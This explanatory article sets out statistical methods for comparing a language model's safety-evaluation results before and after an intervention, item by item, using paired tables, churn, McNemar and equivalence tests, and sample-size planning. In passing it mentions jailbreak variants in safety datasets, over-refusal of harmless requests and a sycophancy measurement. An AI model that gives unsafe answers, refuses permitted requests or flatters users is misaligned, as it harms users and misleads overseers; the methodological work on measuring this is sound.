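# Comparing a Model Before and After a Safety Method, Item by Item

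## What does a comparison on the same prompts show that two averages do not?

A safety evaluation tests how often a language model does something it should not. Developers or outside researchers give the model a fixed set of prompts, such as requests for help with a crime or tasks in which it operates a computer and could do damage. Each prompt, question or scenario is an *item*. A *judge*, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then labels the model's answer to each item safe or unsafe. For GPT-5, OpenAI used language models to check each answer against the company's policies. The *unsafe rate* is the share of items that get an unsafe answer. Some developers instead report the share of safe answers, which is one minus the unsafe rate.

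A single unsafe rate means little because it depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. People run these evaluations mainly to compare a model before and after an *intervention*, meaning any deliberate change to the model or to the way it runs. Interventions include extra training on human preferences, safety instructions in the system prompt (the text an operator puts ahead of the conversation), and *steering*, which alters the model's internal activations as it writes. Changes that engineers make for other reasons also count, since they can shift safety behaviour by accident. These include *quantization*, which stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and moving from one version of a model to the next.

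Developers usually report such comparisons as averages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. Astra's rate of safe answers in each category of harm was equal to or higher than Sol's. But readers cannot tell from these rates how many conversations Astra handled worse than Sol, even in a category where Astra's rate is higher. To find out, they would need to compare the two models' answers in each conversation.

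### The table behind the two averages

Suppose both versions of a model answer the same N items. Each item then has one label from before the intervention and one from after, and the two labels can combine in only four ways:

| | Unsafe after | Safe after |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe before** | a: unsafe both times | b: fixes |
| **Safe before** | c: new failures | d: safe both times |

A *fix* is an item that was unsafe before the intervention and safe after it. A *new failure* is an item that was safe before and unsafe after; papers on model updates call the equivalent a *negative flip*. Fixes and new failures are both *discordant items*, meaning that their label differs between the two versions. *Churn* is the share of all items that are discordant, (b + c) / N.

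The unsafe rate before the intervention is (a + b) / N and the rate after it is (a + c) / N. Subtract the first from the second and a drops out:

net change = (a + c) / N − (a + b) / N = (c − b) / N = (new failures − fixes) / N

Scoring the items one at a time gives the same result. An unsafe answer scores 1 and a safe answer scores 0. The *paired difference* for an item is its score after the intervention minus its score before, so a fix counts as −1, a new failure as +1 and every other item as 0. The *net change* is the average of these differences. A negative value is an improvement, both for a single item and for the average.

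The same method works for harmless prompts, with a score of 1 now marking an *over-refusal*, the refusal of a request that the model should have answered. Safety methods can lower the unsafe rate while increasing over-refusal, so developers often report both, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 in 2026. The harmful and harmless prompts need separate tables, because in a merged table a fix on a bomb-making request would cancel out a new refusal on a chemistry question.

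As the identity shows, two averages give the net change, which depends only on the difference between new failures and fixes, but not churn, which depends only on their sum. With both figures, a reader can calculate that there were N × (churn − net change) / 2 fixes and N × (churn + net change) / 2 new failures. A developer could therefore supply most of the missing information by also reporting churn for each benchmark.

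### Three ways to lose five points

A model might answer 40 of 200 harmful prompts unsafely before the intervention and 30 of the same 200 after it. Its unsafe rate would fall from 20% to 15%, a net change of −5 percentage points.

In case A, the intervention fixes 10 unsafe items, leaves the other 30 unsafe, and causes no new failures on this test. Churn is 5%.

In case B, the intervention fixes 30 of the 40 originally unsafe items, three times as many as in case A, but it also causes 20 new failures on prompts that the old model handled properly. Churn is 25%. A developer would want to read those 20 prompts first, since they may have something in common, such as a language, a topic or a style of request, that the developer can fix. Researchers disagree about how much such failures should count against a method when the average has improved, but they need to know about the failures to judge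 this.

The averages do set some limits. Fixes must outnumber new failures by 10, and there can be at most 40 fixes because only 40 items were unsafe before. New failures can therefore range from 0 to 30, and churn from 5% to 35%, so 31 different tables would produce the same two averages.

Both cases assume that each version of the model answers a given item the same way every time. Language models generally don't. They write by drawing each next token, a word or piece of a word, at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can meet with a refusal on one occasion and compliance on the next. The chance that a given model answers a given item unsafely is the item's *failure probability*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on item i as

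s<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the average score the model would get over infinitely many attempts at the item, and ε<sub>i</sub> is the random difference between that average and the score on one attempt. If responses are labeled safe or unsafe, x<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model fails the item.

In case C, the intervention slightly lowers the failure probability on every item. Suppose it falls from 0.20 to 0.15 on each of the 200 prompts. On average, the two versions again give 40 and 30 unsafe answers. No prompt has become more dangerous, but if the evaluator collects one answer per item from each version, an item will look like a fix with probability 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17 and like a new failure with probability 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12. Across 200 items, that comes to an average of 34 apparent fixes and 24 apparent new failures. The table therefore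 resembles the one in case B, but with more apparent changes.

It could also look like case A. Suppose 32 of the prompts always got an unsafe answer before and now get one 95% of the time, while the other 168 got one 5% of the time before and now never do. Here too, every failure probability has dropped by 0.05. The expected table has 10 fixes and no new failures.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C, all items alike | Case C, 32 bad items |
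|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe both times | 30 | 10 | 6 | 30.4 |
| Fixes | 10 | 30 | 34 | 10 |
| New failures | 0 | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| Safe both times | 160 | 140 | 136 | 159.6 |
| Net change | −5 points | −5 points | −5 points | −5 points |
| Churn | 5% | 25% | 29% | 5% |

(The figures for case C are averages over many runs of the test, and assume that the answers before and after are independent draws.)

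One answer per item cannot identify case C or establish that any particular new failure reflects a rise in the item's failure probability. The remedy is to collect *repeated answers*, meaning K independent answers from each version to each item, and to use the share of unsafe ones as an estimate of the failure probability. Miller shows that the variance due to luck shrinks in proportion to 1/K. With K = 10, the cases are easy to tell apart, because the items that changed in cases A and B go from ten unsafe answers to none, or the reverse, while in the version of case C where all items are alike, nearly every item gives around two unsafe answers in ten before and one or two after. Ten answers are still too few to detect the 5-point fall on any single item, since luck alone gives the difference between two such shares a standard error of about 17 points.

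Evaluators sometimes try to avoid the problem by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token. Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce noise. In the simplest setting, a true-or-false question that the model answers with one token, a temperature of zero rounds every probability to 0 or 1. If the prompts in case C worked that way, failure probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15 would both round to 0, and the test would find no unsafe answers before or after the intervention, missing both the risk and the improvement.

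A second check, the *null comparison*, compares the observed churn with the churn that arises when nothing relevant has changed. It applies the same paired analysis to two versions that should behave alike, such as one model run twice. If every item had a failure probability of 0.20, two runs of the unchanged model would produce on average 32 apparent fixes and 32 apparent new failures. Case C has fewer new failures than that, 24, so they no longer look alarming.

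The difference between these cases matters in practice only if real changes to models don't all look like case A, and *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) gives some reason to think they often don't. Cacioli sets out the same three patterns as possible explanations of a two-point gain in accuracy, then examines real version updates using ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Between the small open models Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but 306 questions improved and 254 got worse by more than Cacioli's estimate of measurement noise. Of these 560 questions, 84% shifted by at least four answers in ten. This is much closer to case B than to case A, although results on questions about physics and law are weak evidence of how often a safety method will behave this way.

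Cacioli also tested how well a single deterministic answer can replace ten sampled ones, this time on the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Of the 329 questions whose label flipped between the two models' single answers, 83 showed no reliable change across the sampled answers. The single answers also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. The exact shares depend on Cacioli's threshold for a reliable change, and part of the mismatch may come from comparing deterministic answers with sampled ones. Still, the arithmetic of case C would lead one to expect errors in both directions.

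### From a 1947 note to public item-level data

The basic idea dates back to at least 1947, when Quinn McNemar, a psychologist at Stanford, published *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, which gave formulas for judging whether two percentages from the same subjects differ by more than chance. The test that now bears his name compares the number of fixes with the number of new failures and ignores items whose label stayed the same. It suits any before-and-after design with a yes-or-no outcome, and *TRIAGE* (2026), a work on assessing medical AI, describes its wide use in medicine, education and machine learning. Miller similarly advises anyone comparing two language models to work from the differences on each question, because this usually gives a more precise estimate of the average change. Both methods use the pairs to draw conclusions about the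 average rather than to identify which items changed.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science*, brought wide attention in AI to the case for looking at individual items for their own sake. Its best-known example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. That breakdown by group needs only one system. Another example is a true paired comparison, in which an AI system outperformed six radiologists overall at screening for breast cancer but missed several cancers that all six had caught. In the terms of the table above, switching from the radiologists to the AI would have improved results overall but introduced new failures, which the researchers could not easily explain.

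Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to break results down by features that might affect performance and to publish every system's result on every test item. This was rare at the time. They cite a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They attribute this mostly to incentives, since cleaning and releasing the data earns little credit and researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first. They also warn that breaking results down finely can turn up chance patterns, so researchers should choose the features of interest in advance where possible.

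HELM's developers had already set a good example by releasing item-level results for their large set of language-model benchmarks. Others have since built much of the missing infrastructure for sharing such results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common file format with an optional record for each item, along with software that converts the logs of three widely used evaluation tools. Even so, according to the OpenEval paper, evaluators routinely discard item-level evidence once they have computed the averages, and Batzner and colleagues still describe such data as rare.

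Releasing test prompts is a particular concern in safety work because they can end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on the test without being any safer. The OpenEval paper proposes restricted access, held-back items and delayed release. For a before-and-after comparison, a developer who has run both versions on the same prompts can more easily publish the four counts of the two-by-two table, without revealing any prompts. Outsiders could not study which items changed, but they could tell case A from case B.

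Even with item-level files, someone has to check that both results in each pair come from the same prompt. Batzner and colleagues reran HELM benchmarks on three models and tried to match their results with the official ones. They could not compare the runs for one benchmark because a change in row order had led the two runs to draw different examples from the same dataset, even though both followed the same recipe. Settings matter too, because a difference in temperature between two runs can change labels even when the model is the same. Across the 31 reporting formats in Batzner and colleagues' collection, an average of only 23% of records gave the temperature.

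## Is the average change larger than chance, and how many prompts does it take to tell?

In the 200-prompt example, the unsafe rate fell from 20% to 15%. The 200 prompts are a sample from the much larger set of requests people might make, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. A second run on the same prompts would have too, because the model's answers vary. An evaluator has to work out how large a change this variation could produce by itself before attributing the fall to the intervention.

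The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the interval does not include zero, statisticians call the change *significant* at the 5% level. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true net change were zero, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

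### What pairing does to the standard error

An item's scores before and after the intervention each lie some distance above or below their own averages, and the paired difference lies above or below its average by the distance after minus the distance before. Squaring this gives the two squared distances minus twice their product. Averaging over all items then gives

Var(after − before) = Var(after) + Var(before) − 2 Cov(after, before)

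The standard error of the net change is the square root of this variance divided by N. The last term, the covariance, is positive when prompts that got unsafe answers before the intervention tend to get them afterwards too.

Someone who has only the two averages cannot calculate the covariance and has to leave it out. With yes-or-no labels, each variance is p(1 − p), where p is the unsafe rate. The two variances add up to 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875, so the standard error is √(0.2875 / 200), or 3.8 percentage points. The fall of 5 points is only 1.3 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.19.

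The missing term is the covariance, which we can calculate from the labels for each item. It equals the share of items that were unsafe both times minus the product of the two unsafe rates. In case A, with 10 fixes and no new failures, the covariance is 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.12 and the standard error drops to 1.5 points. In case B, with 30 fixes and 20 new failures, the covariance is only 0.02 and the standard error is 3.5 points. A quicker way to get these standard errors is to use the paired differences directly. Every discordant item has a difference of +1 or −1, which squares to 1, so the variance of the differences equals churn minus the square of the net change. For a given net change and number of items, higher churn therefore makes the estimate less precise.

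| | Case A | Case B | Case C, all items alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes / new failures | 10 / 0 | 30 / 20 | 34 / 24 |
| Unpaired standard error | 3.8 points | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Paired standard error | 1.5 points | 3.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Paired 95% interval | −8.0 to −2.0 | −11.9 to +1.9 | −12.4 to +2.4 |
| Unpaired p-value | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

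Pairing reduces the standard error when some prompts are harder than others and both versions tend to fail on the same ones. In case C, every prompt has the same failure probability, so there are no differences between prompts to cancel out and pairing doesn't reduce the standard error. If the intervention mostly fixes prompts that used to fail and breaks ones that used to pass, the paired formula can give a larger standard error than the unpaired one, and the larger figure is the correct one.

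The gain from pairing is usually worthwhile on real benchmarks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five small open models with each other on four benchmarks. In the median comparison, a paired analysis needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one. The same items should be hard for two versions of a model at least as often as for two unrelated models, unless the intervention is drastic.

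### From counts to p-values

The exact McNemar test treats each discordant item as a coin toss. If the intervention made no difference on average, a discordant item would be as likely to be a new failure as a fix. In case A, all ten discordant items changed in the same direction. The probability of this happening by chance, counting both directions, is 2 × (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.002. In case B, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about 20% of the time. The same 5-point fall is therefore strong evidence of an average change in case A and weak evidence in case B, although the unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.19 for both.

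The test cannot reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six discordant items, however many prompts the evaluator ran. Five fixes and no new failures give p = 0.06, and six give p = 0.03.

The *paired bootstrap* addresses the same question by resampling. A program draws 200 items at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each item's two labels together, calculates the net change, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

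In the *sign-flip permutation test*, the program instead keeps all the items and swaps each item's before and after labels with probability one half, as if the intervention had no effect. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets with a net change at least as large as the real one. With yes-or-no labels, swapping affects the net change only for discordant items, so this is the exact McNemar test again.

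Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that the bootstrap, the coin-toss test and the variance formula all lead to nearly the same calculation when the net change is small compared with churn:

z = (fixes − new failures) / √(fixes + new failures)

This z-score, the change divided by its standard error, is 3.2 in case A and 1.4 in case B. Kotawala simulated five versions of the paired test on 500 items and found that all had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. The exact test was slightly less likely to detect a real difference. On one benchmark with 295 discordant items in one direction and 249 in the other, the approximate test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054. An evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results, so that the choice can't depend on which side of 0.05 each p-value falls.

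Some judges rate harmfulness on a scale, such as 0 to 10, and repeated answers also produce graded scores, such as three unsafe answers out of ten. McNemar's test doesn't work on graded scores. The usual choice is a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its paired standard error, but the bootstrap and the sign-flip test also work without modification. All three give more weight to an item that moves by six points than to one that moves by one. They can also detect a shift in severity even when no answer changes from safe to unsafe or back.

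Existing software can run these analyses. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that reads a table of item scores and returns the average difference with its confidence interval and p-value. It includes the permutation, bootstrap and McNemar tests. A permutation test with 9,999 random shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 1 in 10,000, so anyone correcting for many comparisons may need more shuffles.

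For a large effect, the choice of test hardly matters. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) introduces a defence for AI agents and reports exact McNemar tests on attacks with and without it. In 1,050 pairs, the defence blocked 385 attacks that succeeded without it, while 11 attacks succeeded only with the defence in place. The reported p-value is 2 × 10<sup>−78</sup>. If several models faced the same attack tasks, the pairs are not fully independent and the true p-value is larger, but chance still could not explain a split of 385 to 11.

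### Related prompts and repeated tests

The calculations so far assume that items are independent. Safety datasets often break this assumption because their builders turn one harmful request into many prompts, by translating it or by adding different *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. If an intervention fixes the model's response to a request in one language, it may well fix the response in others, so ten such prompts carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

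Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. If d<sub>i</sub> is the paired difference on item i and d̄ is the net change, then

SE<sub>clustered</sub> = (1/N) √( Σ<sub>groups</sub> ( Σ<sub>i in group</sub> (d<sub>i</sub> − d̄) )² )

When items in a group move together, their deviations add up before squaring instead of cancelling. Miller applied the single-model version of this formula to real evaluations. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. On another, it was only 10% larger.

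The differences between two models' scores can be less clustered than the scores themselves, because a passage that is hard for both models lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. Kotawala checked this on MMLU-Pro by comparing models ranked next to each other and grouping the questions by the benchmark's 14 subjects. For most pairs, the differences were almost unrelated within subjects. But for one pair whose gap came largely from a few subjects, accounting for clustering raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap from 433 to 13,621. The same problem could arise with a safety method that works mainly on one type of attack.

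Adding more variants of the same few requests adds little precision. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew repeated samples of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that generates many variants of each problem template. With 100 different templates, one model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across samples. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, it was 9.2 points. Clustered methods are less reliable with so few groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with 10 templates, and 53% of the time on a coding benchmark with tasks from just two software projects. Qiu gets better intervals by estimating from earlier results how similar related items are. These figures are for single scores, and comparing two versions would require the same estimate for the paired differences.

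Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), an experiment on robot control, has three before-and-after pairs for each test scene. It relies on a bootstrap that resamples whole scenes, because McNemar's test would treat the pairs as independent, which can make p-values too small. In a safety test with ten answers per prompt, the simplest solution is to average the ten and keep one difference per prompt.

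Running many tests makes a false positive more likely. If an intervention has no effect and an evaluator tests 20 independent categories of harm at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The *Bonferroni* correction limits the chance of any false positive by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. *Holm's* method does the same but finds at least as many significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is more lenient and is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%.

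Chandrahas applied Holm's method to a published comparison of nine models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. Only the averages were public, so Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests, and paired tests might well have distinguished more of the models.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a developer less likely to claim improvements that aren't real, but more likely to miss a category that got worse. It seems reasonable to apply strict corrections to claims of improvement and to follow up possible harms on weaker evidence, ideally with fresh prompts.

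### Why a non-significant result does not show that safety is unchanged

Developers often want to show that a change, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, had no effect on safety. A non-significant McNemar test does not establish this, because a test can miss a real effect, especially when it uses few prompts. Suppose 200 prompts yield 12 fixes and 18 new failures. The unsafe rate has risen by 3 points, with p = 0.36, but the 90% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to +7.5 points, so the data are compatible with a substantial loss of safety.

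An *equivalence test* assumes that the change is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first declares a margin, the largest change considered too small to matter, and then has to reject two hypotheses, each at the 5% level, that the true change is above +margin and that it is below −margin. Both are rejected when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. If the only concern is a loss of safety, one of the two tests is enough. In case B, the 90% interval runs from −10.8 to +0.8 points. This is too wide to show equivalence within 5 points, but it gives reasonable evidence that the intervention hasn't raised the unsafe rate by a whole point.

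*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance. The paper also applied tests for difference and for equivalence to public item-level results on general abilities. In 78% of 309 comparisons from one vendor's recent releases, the data neither showed a difference nor established equivalence within 2 points. Most of these evaluations were too small to do either.

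Researchers have used equivalence tests on safety in at least two cases. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) covers a technique that speeds up text generation by having a small model draft words and the main model check them. McNemar tests of the technique's more permissive variant found no significant change for any of three pairs of models. The equivalence tests are more informative, and they showed equivalence within 3 points in 25 of 27 comparisons. The two exceptions were tests of general ability where the observed difference was zero and the standard interval formula failed.

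In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored evaluations of models with and without *scaffolds*, the software that turns a model into an agent. One common scaffold lowered the measured safety score by an average of 0.8 points. This drop was statistically significant but also equivalent to no change within the preregistered margin of 2 points, so the effect is probably real and probably small. An average over models can still hide large differences between them. With a different scaffold, one model did 16.8 points worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while another did 18.8 points better.

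The conclusion depends on the margin, which statistics can't supply. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. That is sensible for translation quality, but a safety margin should depend on the harm at stake. Three more unsafe answers per hundred might be tolerable if they are mildly rude replies but unacceptable if they are instructions for making a nerve agent.

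Equivalence also concerns only the average, so results on individual items can still change. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression, but in 128 of these the compressed model got different items right. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026), one way of prompting GPT-4.1 mini did not significantly change its accuracy on a multiple-choice test, but the share of questions on which its answer depended on the order of the options fell by 7.6 points.

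### Small tests

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Miller recommends the rule for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations of a single model tested on 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. In small paired comparisons, intervals from both the standard formula and the bootstrap also contained the true value too rarely. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that all rates are equally likely and updates on the paired results.

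A shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 items is mild, and treating borderline results with caution is usually enough to handle it. But Bowyer and colleagues drew their true rates evenly between 0 and 1. A well-trained model may fail on only a handful of safety prompts, and then the number of discordant items matters more than the total. If two versions get the same labels on all 50 prompts in a test, the standard formula gives a net change of zero with a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But even if 5.8% of all such prompts were discordant, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

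### More prompts or more answers?

The net change is uncertain for two reasons: the evaluator happened to choose these prompts, and the model happened to give these answers. Wang calls the first *data noise* and the second *prediction noise*. Their variances add up. With K answers per item from each version,

SE² = ( ω² + (σ²<sub>before</sub> + σ²<sub>after</sub>) / K ) / N

Here ω² is the variance across items in the true change, meaning the change in failure probability, and each σ² is the average variance of a single answer around its item's failure probability. More items shrink both kinds of noise, while more answers per item shrink only the second. The three cases show how much this can matter:

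| Standard error of the net change | 200 items, 1 answer each | 200 items, 10 answers each | 2,000 items, 1 answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Case B | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Case C, all items alike | 3.8 points | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |

In cases A and B, each version always answers an item the same way, so asking again adds no information. In case C, all the uncertainty comes from variation in the answers, so asking each question ten times is as good as adding 1,800 new prompts. The 5-point fall is then clear, at more than four standard errors. For a fixed total number of answers, new prompts measure the average at least as well as repeats. Repeats are attractive because good test prompts are hard to write, whereas another answer takes only computing time.

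Real models lie somewhere between these extremes, and Wang measured where, using millions of results on individual questions. For typical pairs of models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise once the analysis was paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these approximate figures for a model that solves about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
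|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone helps only moderately because each removes one source of noise and leaves the other. Together they let an evaluator detect differences three to six times smaller.

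Wang's other main example compares two training runs that started from the same model, evaluated on the 500 software-engineering tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One run scored higher throughout training, but an unpaired bootstrap could not distinguish the two. A paired bootstrap gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised the z-score to 3.5. If all the noise had come from the answers, averaging would have multiplied the z-score by √5, to 3.8, so data noise evidently contributed little. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), the project's data page, supports this with results from 150 models on the same benchmark. The typical paired standard error is 1.9 points, and data noise alone would give only 0.22.

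These results are encouraging for comparisons of closely related versions of a model, but Wang's data all come from tests of whether an answer is correct, and safety tests may have a different mixture of noise. If a model almost always refuses some requests and almost always grants others, its answers to each prompt vary little, so repeating them helps little. The mixture also depends on temperature. On one coding benchmark, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A pilot run with a few answers to each prompt would show which kind dominates in a particular safety test. The spread of the averaged differences still contains some prediction noise, which the evaluator has to subtract before estimating ω².

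With enough answers, even a drop in failure probability from 20.0% to 19.9% on every prompt becomes statistically significant, so a developer still has to decide whether a change is large enough to matter. An average can also mislead if people can try repeatedly. Suppose one version fails one time in ten on every harmful prompt, while another always fails on a fifth of them and never on the rest. The first has the lower unsafe rate, 10% against 20%, but a persistent user could get an unsafe answer to every prompt from it and to only a fifth of them from the second.

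### Choosing the number of prompts in advance

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a change of a given size. Evaluators conventionally aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. With one answer per item, the required number of items is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (churn − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the net change the evaluator wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Miller gives a more general version that allows for repeated answers. Kotawala calls Miller's formula unpaired, but it does subtract the covariance.

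| Goal | Churn 5% | Churn 10% | Churn 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a change of 5 points | 150 items | 310 items | 780 items |
| Detect a change of 2 points | 970 items | 1,950 items | 4,900 items |
| Detect a change of 1 point | 3,900 items | 7,800 items | 19,600 items |
| Show equivalence within 2 points, if the true change is zero | 1,070 items | 2,140 items | 5,350 items |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. In the running example, 200 prompts are enough to detect a 5-point fall if churn is around 5%, as in case A. With the 25% churn of case B, the evaluator would need nearly four times as many. The evaluator can estimate churn beforehand from a pilot or from an earlier comparison on the same prompts. The formula slightly underestimates the number of prompts needed when only a handful of discordant items are expected.

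The figures for equivalence are higher than those in Singh's tables. Singh also aims for 80% power, but uses 0.84 in the formula where an equivalence test needs 1.28, because the test has to succeed on both sides. With Singh's item counts, the test would succeed only 60% of the time even if the true change were zero.

Miller works through an example in which question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator wants to detect a gap of 3 points. Miller uses a paired variance of 1/9 and calculates that this takes 969 questions, but the stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which requires about 727. The advice to plan for around 1,000 questions is still sensible for gaps of about 3 points. In a related example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest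 detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, or from 12.9 to 6.8 with the corrected variance.

Kotawala describes a tempting shortcut that can mistakenly halve the number of questions required. To account for pairing, an evaluator takes the sample size for two independent groups and multiplies it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. This works only if the original sample size accounts for the variance of both models. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, a formula that includes only one model's variance gives 736 questions, which the shortcut reduces to 515. The correct number is 1,028. With 515 questions, the evaluator would have about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, instead of the intended 80%.

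Published rankings often fall short of the 80% standard. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and calculated how many questions each would need to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The benchmark had too few questions in 11 of the 40. These included all seven comparisons with a gap of 2 points or less, and none with a gap above 5 points. Correcting for the number of comparisons raised the total to 14.

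These 11 gaps are *unresolved* in Kotawala's terms, but that doesn't mean they are all non-significant, because a gap needs a z-score of at least 2.8 to be resolved and only 1.96 to be significant. A ratio based on the observed gap contains no information beyond the p-value. It mainly shows how large a benchmark would have to be. For example, the comparison that gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 found a gap of 0.46 points over 10,042 questions, and would have needed about 20,000. For a safety test, it makes more sense to do the calculation before collecting any answers, with δ set to the smallest change that would affect the decision to release the model.

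## How often do safety labels change when nothing important has changed?

A significance test on the net change doesn't tell an evaluator which changed labels to take seriously. Some labels would have changed even if the evaluator had run the same model twice. On an item with failure probability p, two independent runs give an unsafe answer and then a safe one with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse order is equally likely. The label therefore differs between the runs with probability

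2p(1 − p)

This is 18% at p = 0.1 and 50% at p = 0.5. It falls to zero for items that the model always or never fails. The average over all N items is the churn to expect from noise alone:

expected churn = (2/N) Σ p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)

On average, half of these changes look like fixes and half like new failures.

An evaluator has to measure expected churn because the unsafe rate does not determine it. With an unsafe rate of 20%, expected churn is 32% if every prompt gets an unsafe answer one time in five, but zero if a fifth of the prompts always get unsafe answers and the rest never do. The evaluator can estimate churn by collecting repeated answers to each item and finding the share of all answer pairs whose labels differ. If one answer in five is unsafe, 4 of the 10 pairs differ, so the estimate for that item is 40%. Putting the observed share of 0.2 into 2p(1 − p) would give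 only 32%, because that formula underestimates churn on average when there are few answers.

Noise changes many labels but moves the average much less, because fixes and new failures mostly cancel. With 200 items and 10% churn from noise, about 20 labels would change, but the average would typically move only around 2 points in either direction, based on the paired formula for the standard error.

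Similar algebra separates noise from real change when the two versions differ. If an item's failure probability is p before the intervention and q after it, its label differs with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The terms p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) add up to the average churn of each version against itself. The rest of the churn is the mean squared change in failure probability. In case B, neither version has any noise, so the 25% churn is all real. In case C, the failure probability falls from 0.20 to 0.15 on every item. Churn is 29%, of which noise accounts for 28.75 points and the change in failure probability accounts for the other 0.25 points (0.05² = 0.0025). Churn is therefore sensitive to large changes on a few items but measures small changes on many items very poorly.

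### Twenty answers to the same request

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all receive the same label.

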